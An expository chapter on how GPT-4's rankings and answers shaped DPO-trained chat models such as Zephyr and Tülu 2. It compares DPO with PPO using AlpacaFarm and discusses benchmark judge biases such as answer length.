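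## How GPT-4 entered the best-known DPO models, and how much of their gain it explains

Much of DPO's reputation comes from two chat models released in late 2023, Zephyr-7B and Tülu 2 70B. Both performed very well for open models, and both learned from GPT-4, which ranked the answers in their preference pairs and wrote some of them. GPT-4 also judged the finished models.

### Zephyr-7B

In *Zephyr* (2023), Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face set out to train a small chat model entirely by distillation, with no human labels. They started from Mistral 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. For SFT they used UltraChat, which contains 1.47 million dialogues generated by GPT-3.5, OpenAI's weaker predecessor to GPT-4. A first model trained on the whole dataset got capitalisation wrong and opened answers with phrases such as "I don't have personal experiences",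 even when the user had only asked how to clean a car. The team then filtered the data to about 200,000 dialogues.

The preference pairs came from UltraFeedback, which has about 64,000 prompts, each with four answers from different models and GPT-4's scores for all four. The team used the answer with the highest average score as the chosen one and picked the rejected one at random from the other three, because always taking the worst would have made the pairs too easy to tell apart. They trained the final model for one epoch on the SFT data and three epochs on the pairs, with $\beta = 0.1$. A typical training run took two to four hours on 16 GPUs.

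GPT-4 was the judge on both of Zephyr's main benchmarks. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 scores answers to two-turn questions from 1 to 10. AlpacaEval measures how often GPT-4 prefers a model's answers to those of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, over 805 prompts. Zephyr scored 7.34 on MT-Bench and 90.6% on AlpacaEval. Llama 2 Chat 70B, a model ten times larger that Meta had trained with reinforcement learning on a large amount of human feedback, scored 6.86 and 92.7%.

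Tunstall and colleagues also measured what each stage contributed, using one pass of DPO instead of three:

| Training of Mistral 7B | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| DPO only | 4.76 | 30.8% |
| SFT on UltraChat | 6.64 | 85.7% |
| SFT on UltraChat, then SFT on UltraFeedback's top-ranked answers | 6.19 | 78.5% |
| SFT on UltraChat, then DPO on UltraFeedback | 7.00 | 86.1% |

They describe DPO as giving a large increase on both benchmarks, but the AlpacaEval gain in this table is only 0.4 points, and each score has a standard error of about 1.2. Most of the final model's gain on AlpacaEval came from its longer training.

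The third row shows that the model got worse when it imitated the answers GPT-4 had ranked highest, while DPO on the same dataset made it better. GPT-4 had not written most of those top-ranked answers, so this result does little to rule out the idea that GPT-4's answers explain Zephyr's success.

### How UltraFeedback was built

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *UltraFeedback*, collected 63,967 prompts from six public datasets. They had four models, chosen at random from a pool of 17, answer each prompt. The pool contained GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Google's Bard and 14 open models ranging from Alpaca-7B to Llama 2 Chat 70B. They also gave each model a randomly chosen principle to follow, such as honesty or helpfulness, so the answers would differ more.

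GPT-4 then scored every answer from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. To make the scores more consistent, Cui and colleagues gave it a written standard for each score and all four answers at once, and required a reason with each score.

If every model was equally likely to be drawn, GPT-4 answered only 4 in 17 prompts, or about 15,000, so the top-ranked answer to roughly three-quarters of the prompts came from a weaker model. At least one of the three commercial models answered about 58% of the prompts, and the top-ranked answer to the rest came from an open model. Imitating these answers after SFT on GPT-3.5's could easily make a model worse. The third row of Zephyr's table tests imitation of the best of four answers from a mix of models, which is much weaker training than imitating GPT-4.

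UltraFeedback still fails even level 1 of the definition of "without a stronger teacher", because models much stronger than Mistral 7B wrote many of its answers. It also fails level 2, because GPT-4 did all the ranking.

GPT-4's rankings are reasonably good. Cui and colleagues asked three students to compare 400 pairs, with ties allowed, so chance agreement was 33%. GPT-4 agreed with an individual student 59.7% of the time on average, slightly more often than the students agreed with one another (54.7% to 58.1%). It agreed with the students' majority vote 68.6% of the time. A model trained on these labels therefore learns something about human preferences as well as GPT-4's.

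### Tülu 2

*Camels in a Changing Climate* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2023) applied Zephyr's DPO recipe to Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. The 70B model was the largest DPO model released at that point, and its training showed that DPO was still stable at this size.

Tülu 2's SFT data contained 326,154 examples. About 65% came from five collections of OpenAI models' output, and others came from people or older language-processing datasets. The largest of the five collections, ShareGPT, contributed about 114,000 examples from conversations that users had shared online. GPT-4 wrote about 50,000 examples in two other collections. It also wrote answers in Tülu 2's preference pairs, ranked the pairs and judged the result.

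| Size | MT-Bench, SFT → DPO | AlpacaEval, SFT → DPO | Change in average answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 6.30 → 6.27 | 73.9% → 85.1% | +15% |
| 13B | 6.70 → 7.00 | 78.9% → 89.5% | +37% |
| 70B | 7.49 → 7.89 | 86.6% → 95.1% | +40% |

AlpacaEval scores rose by 8 to 11 points at every model size, but MT-Bench scores did not change at 7B, even though GPT-4 judged both. Among tests with fixed answers, the 70B model's scores hardly changed on MMLU's exam questions (67.3% to 67.8%) or grade-school mathematics (73.0% to 71.5%). Its score on TydiQA, which tests question answering in several languages, fell from 53.6 to 35.8, probably because the training data was mostly English. DPO seems to have changed the style of the answers more than the model's abilities.

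Part of the AlpacaEval gain may come from GPT-4's biases as a judge. GPT-4 is known to favour long answers and models distilled from it, which Tunstall and colleagues name as the main limitation of their study. DPO made Tülu 2's answers longer, although they were still shorter than those of most open models with similar scores.

UltraFeedback also contains the prompts of TruthfulQA, a benchmark that tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. Ivison and colleagues noticed this and left TruthfulQA out of comparisons that involved models trained on UltraFeedback. The Zephyr paper had included TruthfulQA and reported that Zephyr scored best among the 7B models.

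In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Ivison (2023) warned that scores may be inflated when a model trains on GPT output and GPT-4 then judges it. The 70B DPO model was therefore also tested on Chatbot Arena, where users vote between answers to their own prompts. Users also rated it well, placing it level with a March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 and above every other open model on the site. Ivison gives no rating for the SFT-only version, however, so it is unclear from the votes how much of this rating came from DPO.

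Small differences between these scores mean little. Zephyr scored 90.6% on AlpacaEval in its own paper and 86.3% in the Tülu 2 paper, a gap half as large as the whole DPO gain of Tülu 2 70B. According to a reply in a Hugging Face discussion about the gap, the Tülu 2 evaluation always took the most probable next token, while Zephyr's developers had sampled, and a rerun alone can move the score by one or two points.

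### Reward-model methods learned from GPT-4 too

PPO can use GPT-4's feedback too. Cui and colleagues had themselves combined UltraFeedback with three datasets of human preferences to train a reward model with 13 billion parameters. They then ran PPO on UltraLM-13B, a chat model, for 80 rounds of 512 sampled answers each. The model's average win rate on three benchmarks judged by GPT-4 rose from 52.9% to 69.7%.

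Sampling 16 answers to each prompt and keeping the one with the highest reward produced an even larger gain on AlpacaEval, raising the win rate from 76.5% to 91.5% with no further training of the chat model. A reward model that has learned GPT-4's preferences can evidently add 15 points on a benchmark judged by GPT-4, whatever algorithm a developer uses with it.

Human judges confirmed most of the PPO gain, though it was less even across sets of prompts. On 266 pairs, the PPO model won an average of 67.3% with GPT-4 as the judge and 64.3% with human judges. Its win rate was higher with GPT-4 than with people on one set of prompts (61.0% against 46.3%) and lower on another (57.1% against 68.1%).

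Starling-7B, which researchers at UC Berkeley released in late 2023, is the best-known model trained on GPT-4's preferences without DPO. Its data came from Nectar, a dataset for which GPT-4 ranked seven models' answers to each of 183,000 prompts. Each set of seven answers makes 21 pairs, which is consistent with the total of 3.8 million pairs given in Finxter's *Starling-7B*. GPT-4 tended to rate the first and second answers it read highest, but the researchers developed a way around this, according to The Decoder's *Starling-7B is a compact but capable LLM trained with AI feedback*.

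According to the model card *Starling LM 7B alpha* on Hugging Face, the developers started from an existing chat model, OpenChat 3.5, and trained it using a reward model and advantage-induced policy alignment (APA), an online reinforcement-learning method. For a later version, Starling-LM-7B-beta, they used PPO and a larger reward model, and it scored 8.12 on MT-Bench, according to its own Hugging Face card.

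| Model | Who wrote the SFT answers | Who wrote the answers in the pairs | Who ranked them | Method | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | GPT-3.5 | 17 models, including GPT-4 | GPT-4 | DPO | 6.64 → 7.34 | 85.7% → 90.6% |
| Tülu 2 70B | people, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and others | 17 models, including GPT-4 | GPT-4 | DPO | 7.49 → 7.89 | 86.6% → 95.1% |
| UltraLM-13B-PPO | GPT-3.5 | 17 models, plus human-labelled datasets | GPT-4 and people | PPO | not reported | 80.7% → 86.3% |
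| Starling-7B-alpha | not applicable (began from OpenChat 3.5) | seven models | GPT-4 | APA | 7.81 → 8.09 | 88.5% → 92.0% |

Comparing finished models reveals very little about the algorithms, because the starting model, the SFT data and the rankings all change together. Starling, trained with online reinforcement learning, beat Zephyr, trained with DPO, by 0.75 on MT-Bench. But OpenChat 3.5, the model Starling's developers started from, was already 0.47 ahead of Zephyr, and they also used a different and larger set of rankings. Among the 70B models, Xwin-LM, whose developers used PPO on a stronger model's preferences, scored 95.6% on AlpacaEval, and Tülu 2, trained with DPO, scored 95.1%.

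### The debate at the end of 2023

Nathan Lambert, a co-author of both the Zephyr and Tülu 2 papers, credited the models' success to data and the search for good training settings, not to DPO. In *Do we need RL for RLHF?*, a December 2023 post in his newsletter Interconnects, he wrote that if the two models were breakthroughs, "it was not due to tweaking the optimizer". He thought the breakthrough models used DPO largely by chance, with help from the UltraFeedback dataset and DPO's ease of implementation.

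The learning rate was probably the setting that mattered most. Both models used $5 \times 10^{-7}$, about 600 times lower than the $3 \times 10^{-4}$ that Lambert gives as a common default. Two weeks earlier, in Interconnects' *RLHF progress*, he had also suspected that something about UltraFeedback suited DPO. GPT-4 both labelled the pairs and judged the models, which the same post describes as a form of contamination that is hard to measure.

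Others thought DPO was the weaker method. Raj Ammanabrolu, a professor who works on reinforcement learning, argued that it was a poor fit for initial training on real data because it neither explores nor receives a reward. Starling's developers had tried DPO on OpenChat 3.5 in a preliminary experiment and saw no significant improvement. They suggested that OpenChat had already undergone a different kind of offline preference training, which may have left DPO little to add. Nvidia compared the two methods on its HelpSteer dataset and found a slight edge for PPO, but it used a DPO learning rate of $9 \times 10^{-6}$, 18 times higher than Zephyr's. DPO is so sensitive to this setting that the result is weak evidence against it.

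Archit Sharma, a lead author of the DPO paper, responded by comparing the original loss with two modified versions on dialogue data from Anthropic. All three produced similar win rates, which fits Lambert's view that small changes to the loss mattered less than the data.

His view was still an informed opinion, not a measurement. Neither the Zephyr team nor the Tülu 2 team trained the same model on the same preference pairs with PPO, and Ivison and colleagues listed that comparison as future work. GPT-4 had ranked answers to the prompts in the preference data, but neither team had trained a model on GPT-4's own answers to those prompts. Without that experiment, nobody could tell whether DPO was a good way to use GPT-4 or just one of several ways to copy it.

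### GPT-4's answers compared with GPT-4's rankings

In February 2024, Sharma, Keh and colleagues reported the missing experiment in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*. The six researchers, three of whom had also worked on the original DPO paper, asked whether a developer with access to a strong model should use it to write answers for SFT or to rank answers for DPO.

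They took about 46,000 single-turn prompts from ShareGPT, where GPT-3.5 had written the original answers, and collected new answers to the same prompts from GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. They then trained Llama, Mistral, Mixtral, Yi and DeepSeek models. In the DPO runs, they used 10% of the prompts for SFT and the other 90% for DPO. They chose this split because, in a test with Llama 7B, the first 10% of the data gave most of the benefit of SFT.

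Each preference pair contained one answer from the teacher and one from the SFT model. The more common approach takes both answers from the SFT model, but Sharma and colleagues found that including a teacher's answer worked better. They also used the same model, with the same instructions, to rank the training pairs and to judge the results on AlpacaEval. Both choices favour DPO, since it trains on the exact preferences the test measures.

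With GPT-4 in the role of labeller and judge, they found:

| SFT answers | Preference stage | AlpacaEval result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, all prompts | none | the baseline |
| GPT-3.5, 10% of prompts | DPO on the other 90%, ranked by GPT-4 | often more than 10 points above the baseline, but much less for Llama 7B |
| GPT-4, all prompts | none | equal to or better than GPT-3.5 SFT plus DPO, for every starting model |
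| GPT-4, 10% of prompts | DPO on the other 90%, ranked by GPT-4 | little or no better than GPT-4 SFT alone |

The experiments with Claude in place of GPT-4 gave the same result. DPO helped a lot when the labeller was stronger than the model that wrote the SFT answers, but hardly at all when the same model wrote the answers and labelled the preferences.

GPT-3.5 wrote Zephyr's SFT answers and GPT-4 ranked its preference pairs, so comparing the DPO model with the SFT model attributes everything GPT-4 added to DPO. This is also partly true of Tülu 2, where GPT-4 wrote only about 15% of the SFT examples. If the results carry over, a Zephyr trained by plain SFT on GPT-4's answers would have scored about as well as the DPO model.

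Sharma and colleagues go further and attribute the gains of the preference stage "virtually entirely" to the weaker SFT teacher. The experiments don't quite establish that. They show that GPT-4's answers can replace GPT-4's rankings, which is compatible with DPO being an effective way to learn from rankings. To find out how much of the 10-point gain depends on GPT-4, one would also need a run in which GPT-3.5 both writes the SFT answers and ranks the pairs. They used only GPT-4 and Claude as labellers. (A later section looks at DPO on pairs from weaker models.)

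Using GPT-4 as the judge also complicates the comparison, because it may score the SFT runs higher just for imitating its style. DPO had a similar advantage because GPT-4 also labelled its preference data, and nobody knows which bias is larger. Human judges would have helped, but the study had none.

### Whose answers are in the pairs

Llama 7B gained little from DPO, and Sharma and colleagues tested whether its own poor answers were the cause. They fine-tuned Llama 7B and Mistral 7B on GPT-3.5's answers, built a preference dataset from each model's answers, and trained each model on each dataset. The table gives AlpacaEval win rates, with standard errors in brackets.

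| Model trained with DPO | Pairs with Llama 7B's answers | Pairs with Mistral 7B's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 45.0% (1.8) | 47.6% (1.8) |
| Mistral 7B | 68.5% (1.6) | 71.1% (1.6) |

Both models did better when trained on Mistral's answers, but only by 2.6 points, about one standard error of the difference. Changing the model being trained made a difference of 23.5 points. Llama still did poorly with the better pairs, and Mistral did almost as well when trained on a weaker model's answers as on its own.

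This is mildly encouraging for offline training, because it suggests that the preference pairs need not come from the model itself. But if the datasets followed the study's usual design, half of the answers in both came from GPT-3.5, so the swap changed only the other half. Both datasets were also fixed, so the comparison doesn't measure the effect of sampling new answers from the model as it improves.

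### The 100-action example

To explain why imitation can beat preference training, Sharma and colleagues simulated a choice among 100 actions, ordered from lowest to highest reward. Each action stands for a possible answer. The teacher usually picks actions around the 80th and the student around the 40th. They trained one policy to imitate 500,000 of the teacher's actions, as in SFT. To get a second policy, they drew 500,000 pairs of actions from the student, used the true reward to label each pair, and fitted a reward model to the labelled pairs. They then calculated the optimal policy for that reward model directly from the formula in the previous section, with the student as the reference model and $\beta = 0.1$.

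Preference training improved on the student but remained well below the imitator, even though the teacher was far from perfect. The formula explains the gap. Suppose the student's choices follow a bell curve around action 40 with a standard deviation of 10, and each step up the scale adds 0.02 to the reward. The optimal policy is then the same bell curve moved up by $10^2 \times 0.02 / 0.1 = 20$ actions, to 60, which is still below the imitator's 80.

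Halving $\beta$ would double the shift and bring the student to 80 as well, if the reward model were accurate there. But with these numbers, only a few dozen of the million sampled actions would be at 80 or above, so the reward model would have almost no training data in that region. Sharma and colleagues similarly say of their own simulation that a lower $\beta$ could help in theory, but the policy would begin to exploit errors in the learned reward.

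The simulation uses a reward model and the exact optimum of the KL-penalised objective, not the DPO loss. A perfect PPO run on a fixed reward model would reach the same optimum, so the limitation applies to both DPO and PPO when all the preferences concern a weak student's answers. If the student sometimes samples actions above 80, preference training can make it better than the teacher, which imitation would not be expected to do.

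This explanation fits the language-model experiments less well. The simulation's pairs contain only the student's actions, but half the answers in the real pairs came from the teacher. When GPT-4 was the teacher, the data had plenty of good answers to reinforce, yet DPO still added little to SFT. A simpler explanation here is that both runs were learning to write like GPT-4, and SFT had already learned most of what there was to learn.

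### The PPO runs in the published version

The February 2024 preprint had no PPO experiments, so it could compare DPO only with SFT. Sharma and colleagues added PPO experiments in an appendix to the version published at NeurIPS 2024. They also renamed the approach from "reinforcement learning from AI feedback" to "learning from AI feedback", which is more accurate for a study that relied mainly on DPO.

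The PPO runs used Mistral and the same 10% and 90% split. Their reward model was trained on the same kind of pairs as DPO, with one answer from GPT-3.5 and one from the SFT model, ranked by GPT-4. It predicted GPT-4's choice on 84% of held-out pairs. Across five combinations of learning rate and initial KL penalty, PPO's effect on AlpacaEval win rate ranged from a loss of 0.9 points to a gain of 3.4, while DPO gained 14.4. SFT on GPT-4's answers scored about 20 points higher than PPO, which also put it ahead of DPO.

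Sharma and colleagues suspect that DPO's 11-point lead over PPO reflects their limited computing resources. To save memory, they ran PPO with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole network. They tried only five settings, and the highest learning rate gave the best result, so a wider search might well have found something better.

The pairs may also have favoured DPO. Each one compares an answer from GPT-3.5 with one from Mistral, so a reward model can predict many of GPT-4's choices just by identifying which model wrote each answer. This is of little use in PPO, where Mistral writes every answer, whereas DPO directly raises the probability of GPT-3.5's text whenever GPT-4 preferred it. Sharma and colleagues did not test this explanation, but if it is right, some of DPO's lead came from a stronger model's writing. AlpacaFarm avoids this problem because both methods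 learned from pairs of the model's own answers.

### Why the result may not hold for human feedback

Sharma and colleagues warn against concluding that SFT is also enough when people provide the data. Earlier work, including Ouyang and colleagues' InstructGPT paper, had repeatedly found that preference training improves on SFT with human-written examples.

They suggest that the difference arises because people judge answers better than they write them. A contractor who has to produce thousands of answers may keep them short, or may not know enough to write a good one. The same person can still recognise that a long, well-informed answer is better when a model produces one. Human rankings then contain information that human-written examples lack, so preference training can take a model beyond its SFT data.

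GPT-4, by contrast, can write a detailed answer to almost any of these prompts at little cost. Having it rank two answers can cost more than having it write one, because the input must include the prompt and both answers. For a developer who is allowed to train on GPT-4's output, its answers are therefore hard to beat as training data.

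## AlpacaFarm: a tie between DPO and PPO on the model's own answers

*AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) compared DPO and PPO using pairs in which the model being trained had written both answers. Each method reached a win rate of 46.8%. The pairs contained none of the GPT-3.5 answers that may have favoured DPO in Sharma and colleagues' runs.

AlpacaFarm is a simulator for testing preference-training methods. OpenAI models replace human labellers at about a fiftieth of the cost, so researchers can find out which methods work before paying people. Dubois and colleagues wanted the simulator to rank methods correctly, so they made its preferences noisy.

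### How the experiment worked

The starting point was LLaMA 7B, an open model from Meta with 7 billion parameters. The prompts came from the Alpaca dataset of 52,000 instructions with example answers, and Dubois and colleagues divided 42,000 of them into four parts:

- 10,000 prompts with their example answers, for SFT;
- 10,000 prompts for preference pairs;
- 20,000 prompts without labels, for methods such as PPO that generate new answers;
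- 2,000 prompts for tuning.

After SFT, the model answered each prompt in the second part twice. A pool of 13 simulated labellers, each a combination of a model and a prompt, then chose between the two answers. Five used GPT-4, four used ChatGPT and four used text-davinci-003 (Davinci003). The prompts differed in format and in the examples they contained, and one GPT-4 prompt asked for a preference for long answers while another asked for a preference for short ones. The pool's choices matched the majority vote of three people 65% of the time, about as often as another person's choices did (66%).

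Dubois and colleagues also flipped 25% of the training labels at random. If the pool prefers an answer 80% of the time, the training labels favour it only $0.75 \times 0.8 + 0.25 \times 0.2 = 65\%$ of the time. This halves the margin over a coin toss, from 30 points to 15, and detecting a margin half as large takes roughly four times as many labels. The 10,000 noisy labels therefore carry about as much information as 2,500 clean ones.

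AlpacaFarm added the noise because clean labels gave misleading results. When people supplied the preferences, the win rate rose as a method pushed the reward higher, then fell as the method began to exploit the reward model's errors. With labels from a single GPT-4 prompt, the win rate never fell, and sampling 1,024 answers and keeping the best looked much better than PPO, which was not the case with human preferences. Flipping 25% of the labels was the smallest amount of noise AlpacaFarm tried that made the win rate fall again.

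The test used 805 prompts from five public collections. The same pool, without the flips, compared each model's answer with one from Davinci003.

### The scores

The ± figures are standard errors. In the last column, people both provided the training preferences and judged the results. The two SFT models were trained without preferences, so only the judge changed for them.

| Method | How it works | Win rate, simulated labellers | Win rate, human labellers |
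|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | reinforcement learning on a reward model | 46.8% ± 1.8 | 55.1% ± 1.7 |
| DPO | DPO loss on the pairs | 46.8% ± 1.7 | not run |
| Best-of-1024 | samples 1,024 answers from the SFT model and keeps the one with the highest reward | 45.0% ± 1.7 | 50.7% ± 1.8 |
| Expert iteration | imitates the best of 16 sampled answers | 41.9% ± 1.7 | 45.7% ± 1.7 |
| SFT 52k | SFT on the whole Alpaca dataset | 39.2% ± 1.7 | 40.7% ± 1.7 |
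| SFT 10k | the starting model for the preference methods | 36.7% ± 1.7 | 44.3% ± 1.7 |
| Binary FeedME | imitates the chosen answer in each pair | 36.6% ± 1.7 | 37.9% ± 1.7 |

DPO and binary FeedME learned from the same kind of pairs. Binary FeedME, which imitates the chosen answers, did not improve the model, while DPO added 10 points. Sharma and colleagues had found that imitating GPT-4's answers could replace the preference stage entirely. In AlpacaFarm, the chosen answers were no better than what the model could already write, so the useful information was in the contrast between chosen and rejected answers.

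AlpacaFarm first appeared in May 2023, the same month as DPO, and the version published at NeurIPS 2023 has no DPO result. The researchers added DPO in a later version, but the discussion there still says that methods which learn directly from pairs "do not perform well" and suggests that a reward model may be an important ingredient. That was a fair reading of the results for binary FeedME and a similar baseline, but DPO also learns directly from pairs, and it equalled the best result in the simulator.

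PPO was tuned more thoroughly than DPO. Dubois and colleagues tuned PPO's KL penalty, started its value model from the reward model because this worked better, and found that performance peaked after 40 to 80 steps of a planned 390. For DPO they describe one run, a single pass over the pairs with $\beta = 0.1$ and a peak learning rate of $10^{-5}$. That learning rate is 20 times Zephyr's, and a lower one might have given DPO a better score. PPO also trained on 20,000 extra prompts. At 512 answers per step, 40 steps cover them about once.

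The two methods also had different optima. PPO used $\beta = 0.002$ in the simulator, while DPO used 0.1. With a quarter of the labels flipped, even an answer that the pool always prefers wins only 75% of its comparisons. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that is a reward gap of $\log 3$, or about 1.1. If both methods fit that rate, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the better answer over the worse one by $3^{1/\beta}$. For DPO that is $3^{10}$, or about 59,000. For PPO it is $3^{500}$, so the KL penalty hardly restrains the policy and early stopping has to restrain it instead. The experiment therefore compares two practical recipes, and the theoretical equivalence of DPO and PPO does not predict that these recipes should tie.

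Because PPO's run was short, it also needed little compute. It took less than two hours on eight A100 GPUs, plus about an hour for the reward model, while DPO took less than three hours on four. The difference between the two methods is much smaller than in Ivison and colleagues' runs, where PPO needed days.

### What the tie can exclude

Two identical scores look like strong evidence of equality, but each has an error of its own. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives the usual formula for the standard error of a difference between two models, $A$ and $B$, when their errors are independent:

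$$\mathrm{SE}(A-B) = \sqrt{\mathrm{SE}(A)^2 + \mathrm{SE}(B)^2} = \sqrt{1.8^2 + 1.7^2} \approx 2.5$$

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so PPO could really be almost 5 points better or worse than DPO. That margin is nearly half of the 10 points either method gained over SFT.

DPO and PPO each beat the SFT model by about four standard errors, so neither gain is likely to be due to chance. The result also rules out, at least for these recipes, a gap as large as the 11 points by which DPO beat PPO in Sharma and colleagues' experiment.

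Independence is probably too pessimistic an assumption here. Both models answered the same 805 prompts, and some prompts are harder for any model of this kind. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends calculating the difference prompt by prompt, since the shared difficulty then cancels out:

$$\mathrm{SE}(A-B)^2 = \mathrm{SE}(A)^2 + \mathrm{SE}(B)^2 - 2\rho\,\mathrm{SE}(A)\,\mathrm{SE}(B)$$

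Here $\rho$ is the correlation between the two models' results across prompts, which isn't in AlpacaFarm's tables. A correlation of 0.3 would shrink the margin from 4.9 points to 4.1, and a correlation of 0.5 would shrink it to 3.4. Without pairing, shrinking the margin to one point would have required about 19,000 prompts.

The standard errors measure how much a given trained model's score would change with other prompts, not how much scores vary between training runs. Another random seed, or a PPO run stopped at a different step, could move either score by an unknown amount.

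### How much help the model had

AlpacaFarm meets the level 1 meaning of "without a stronger teacher", because no stronger model wrote any answer in the pairs. It doesn't meet level 2, because OpenAI's models did all the ranking in the simulator.

It fails level 3 as well. The SFT answers came from the Alpaca dataset, and Stanford CRFM's *Alpaca* (2023) states that Davinci003 generated the dataset's 52,000 examples. The model therefore learned to answer by imitating Davinci003. The test then compared its answers with Davinci003's, and four of the 13 judges used Davinci003. Dubois and colleagues found that simulated labellers tend to prefer answers from their own underlying model. This bias could distort a comparison with GPT-4 or ChatGPT, but it should affect DPO and PPO about equally because both started from the same SFT model.

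The PPO run with human preferences comes closer to training without a stronger model's help. People ranked the pairs, so the run meets level 2, and the win rate rose by 10.8 points, from 44.3% to 55.1%. A small qualification is that the researchers dropped a crowd worker who agreed with GPT-4 only about half the time, far less than the others did. AlpacaFarm therefore provides evidence that PPO improves a model without a stronger model's rankings, but no such evidence for DPO. A later section covers DPO runs on AlpacaFarm's released preference sets.

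### Whether people would also see a tie

Dubois and colleagues validated the simulator by ranking the methods twice, once using simulated preferences for both training and evaluation, and once using human preferences for both. The rank correlation was 0.98, where 1 means an identical order.

That correlation includes models the researchers did not train, such as GPT-4 and the base LLaMA 7B. For these, only the judge changed, and almost any judge would rank GPT-4 first and the base LLaMA last. Without such models, the correlation is 0.94 across six methods, because the two rankings differ in one neighbouring pair (people preferred SFT 10k to SFT 52k, and the simulator ranked them the other way round). This is good agreement, but it covers only six methods, and DPO was not one of them.

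A rank correlation also doesn't measure the size of the gaps between methods. PPO led best-of-1024 by 1.8 points in the simulator and by 4.4 with people. Expert iteration gained 5.2 points over SFT in the simulator and 1.4 with people. Sampling error could explain much of these changes, but a tie between DPO and PPO in the simulator could still become a gap of several points with people, in either direction, without changing the order of the other methods.

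There is a more direct test, in which people judged models that had learned from simulated preferences:

| Model | Source of the training preferences | Win rate with human judges |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | people | 55% |
| PPO | a single GPT-4 prompt, no added noise | 50% |
| SFT 10k | none | 44% |
| PPO | 13 simulated labellers, 25% of labels flipped | 43% |

PPO trained on the noisy simulator gained 10 points as measured by the simulator, but human judges found no gain. Each score has a standard error of about 1.7, so the real gain is unlikely to be above 4 points. DPO learned from the same noisy preferences, and no human compared its answers with any others, so human judges might have found no gain for DPO either, despite its 10-point gain on the simulator.

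Dubois and colleagues describe this as a trade-off in designing simulators, since the noise that makes a simulator behave like people also makes the trained model worse. The simulator is therefore for choosing a method, which a developer then reruns on human preferences. But noise can't be the whole explanation, because PPO still gained 11 points from human labels, which were noisy too. A single human label differed from the majority of three others 35% of the time, compared with 43% for the simulated training labels. Some of the difference must come from what the labellers like, or from how PPO was set up, since its KL penalty was ten times stronger in the human runs. In a post introducing AlpacaFarm, the researchers call the transfer from simulated preferences to people "brittle".

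### Longer answers

Preference training made the answers much longer. The SFT model's answers averaged 278 characters. PPO's averaged 638 after 20 steps in the simulator and 863 after 80, and the version trained on human preferences reached 683 after 40 steps. (The main text gives PPO's length as 637 "tokens". This has to be a slip, because the evaluation capped answers at 300 tokens and the appendix lists nearly the same number in characters.)

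People chose the longer of two answers 62% of the time, and the simulated labellers did so 64% of the time. Both also favoured answers with lists. When asked for the five most common causes of stress, the SFT model named work, money, relationships, health and family in one sentence. After PPO, the model gave a numbered list of broadly similar causes with an explanation of each, which many people would find more useful.

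But a longer answer can also win without adding anything true. When asked who made Berlin, the SFT model credited the German people in one short sentence. The PPO model trained in the simulator produced a long history in which the Romans conquered the city and renamed it "Berlinium", and the PPO model trained on human preferences described Otto von Bismarck as a mayor. Dubois and colleagues say they don't know how much of PPO's gain comes from style and how much from correctness.

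In the human results, one score clearly depends on answer length. People gave PPO a higher win rate than ChatGPT, 55.1% against 52.9%, although the PPO model had only 7 billion parameters. The researchers had told ChatGPT to keep its answers short. Its answers averaged 333 characters, about half the length of PPO's. Dubois and colleagues report that on AlpacaEval, which uses a slightly different simulated judge, ChatGPT scored 89% without the restriction and the PPO model scored 44%.

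A later correction tries to separate length from quality. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, estimate what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the baseline's. They fit a regression to the judge's choices, which in slightly simplified notation is:

$$P(\text{model wins on prompt } x) = \sigma\Big(\theta + \phi \tanh\!\big(\tfrac{\Delta_x}{s}\big) + \psi\,\gamma_x\Big)$$

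The number $\theta$ is the model's general advantage over the baseline. $\Delta_x$ is the difference in length between the two answers, $s$ is the standard deviation of that difference, and $\phi$ measures how strongly length affects the judge. The function $\tanh$ levels off, so making an already long answer longer brings little benefit. The last term allows for some prompts being harder than others. The length-controlled win rate is the average of the fitted regression's predicted probabilities over all prompts, with the length term set to zero.

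They tested the correction by asking models for brief or detailed answers. With GPT-4 Turbo as both the baseline and the model under test, asking for detail raised the ordinary win rate from 50% to 64.3%, and asking for brevity lowered it to 22.9%. With the correction, these win rates were 51.6% and 41.9%. Across 38 models, the correction also raised the rank correlation with users' votes on Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98, though this improvement could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

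Some models trained on preferences scored lower. A Mistral model trained with DPO, which picked the best of 16 samples for each answer, fell from 34.9% to 30.0%. A version of GPT-4 whose answers were less than half as long rose from 15.8% to 30.2%, so the Mistral model's 19-point lead disappeared.

If an answer is longer because it contains a useful explanation, the regression that corrects for length may remove some real quality. It also doesn't correct for other biases, such as the preference for lists.

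AlpacaFarm's length tables have no entry for DPO, so it is unknown whether DPO and PPO lengthen answers by different amounts there. In other work, *A Long Way to Go* (2023) found clear increases after PPO in every setting it examined, and *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) measured increases of 10% to 40% after DPO. PPO's answers in AlpacaFarm more than doubled in length, but the SFT answers there were unusually short, so that increase can't be fairly compared with the 10% to 40% for DPO.

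*Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) found that DPO is also prone to this, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. DPO's implicit reward had little or no correlation with length on answers from the training data, but length explained 30% to 46% of the variation in that reward on answers the trained model generated itself. A PPO reward model also tends to go wrong outside the data it learned from.

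However, longer answers account for only part of DPO's gains. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) compared Tülu 2 models before and after DPO, first on ordinary AlpacaEval and then against baseline answers of similar length. With length matched, DPO's gain fell from 4.7 points to 3.2 in one comparison and from 6.5 to 5.1 in another, so between a fifth and a third of the gain depended on length.

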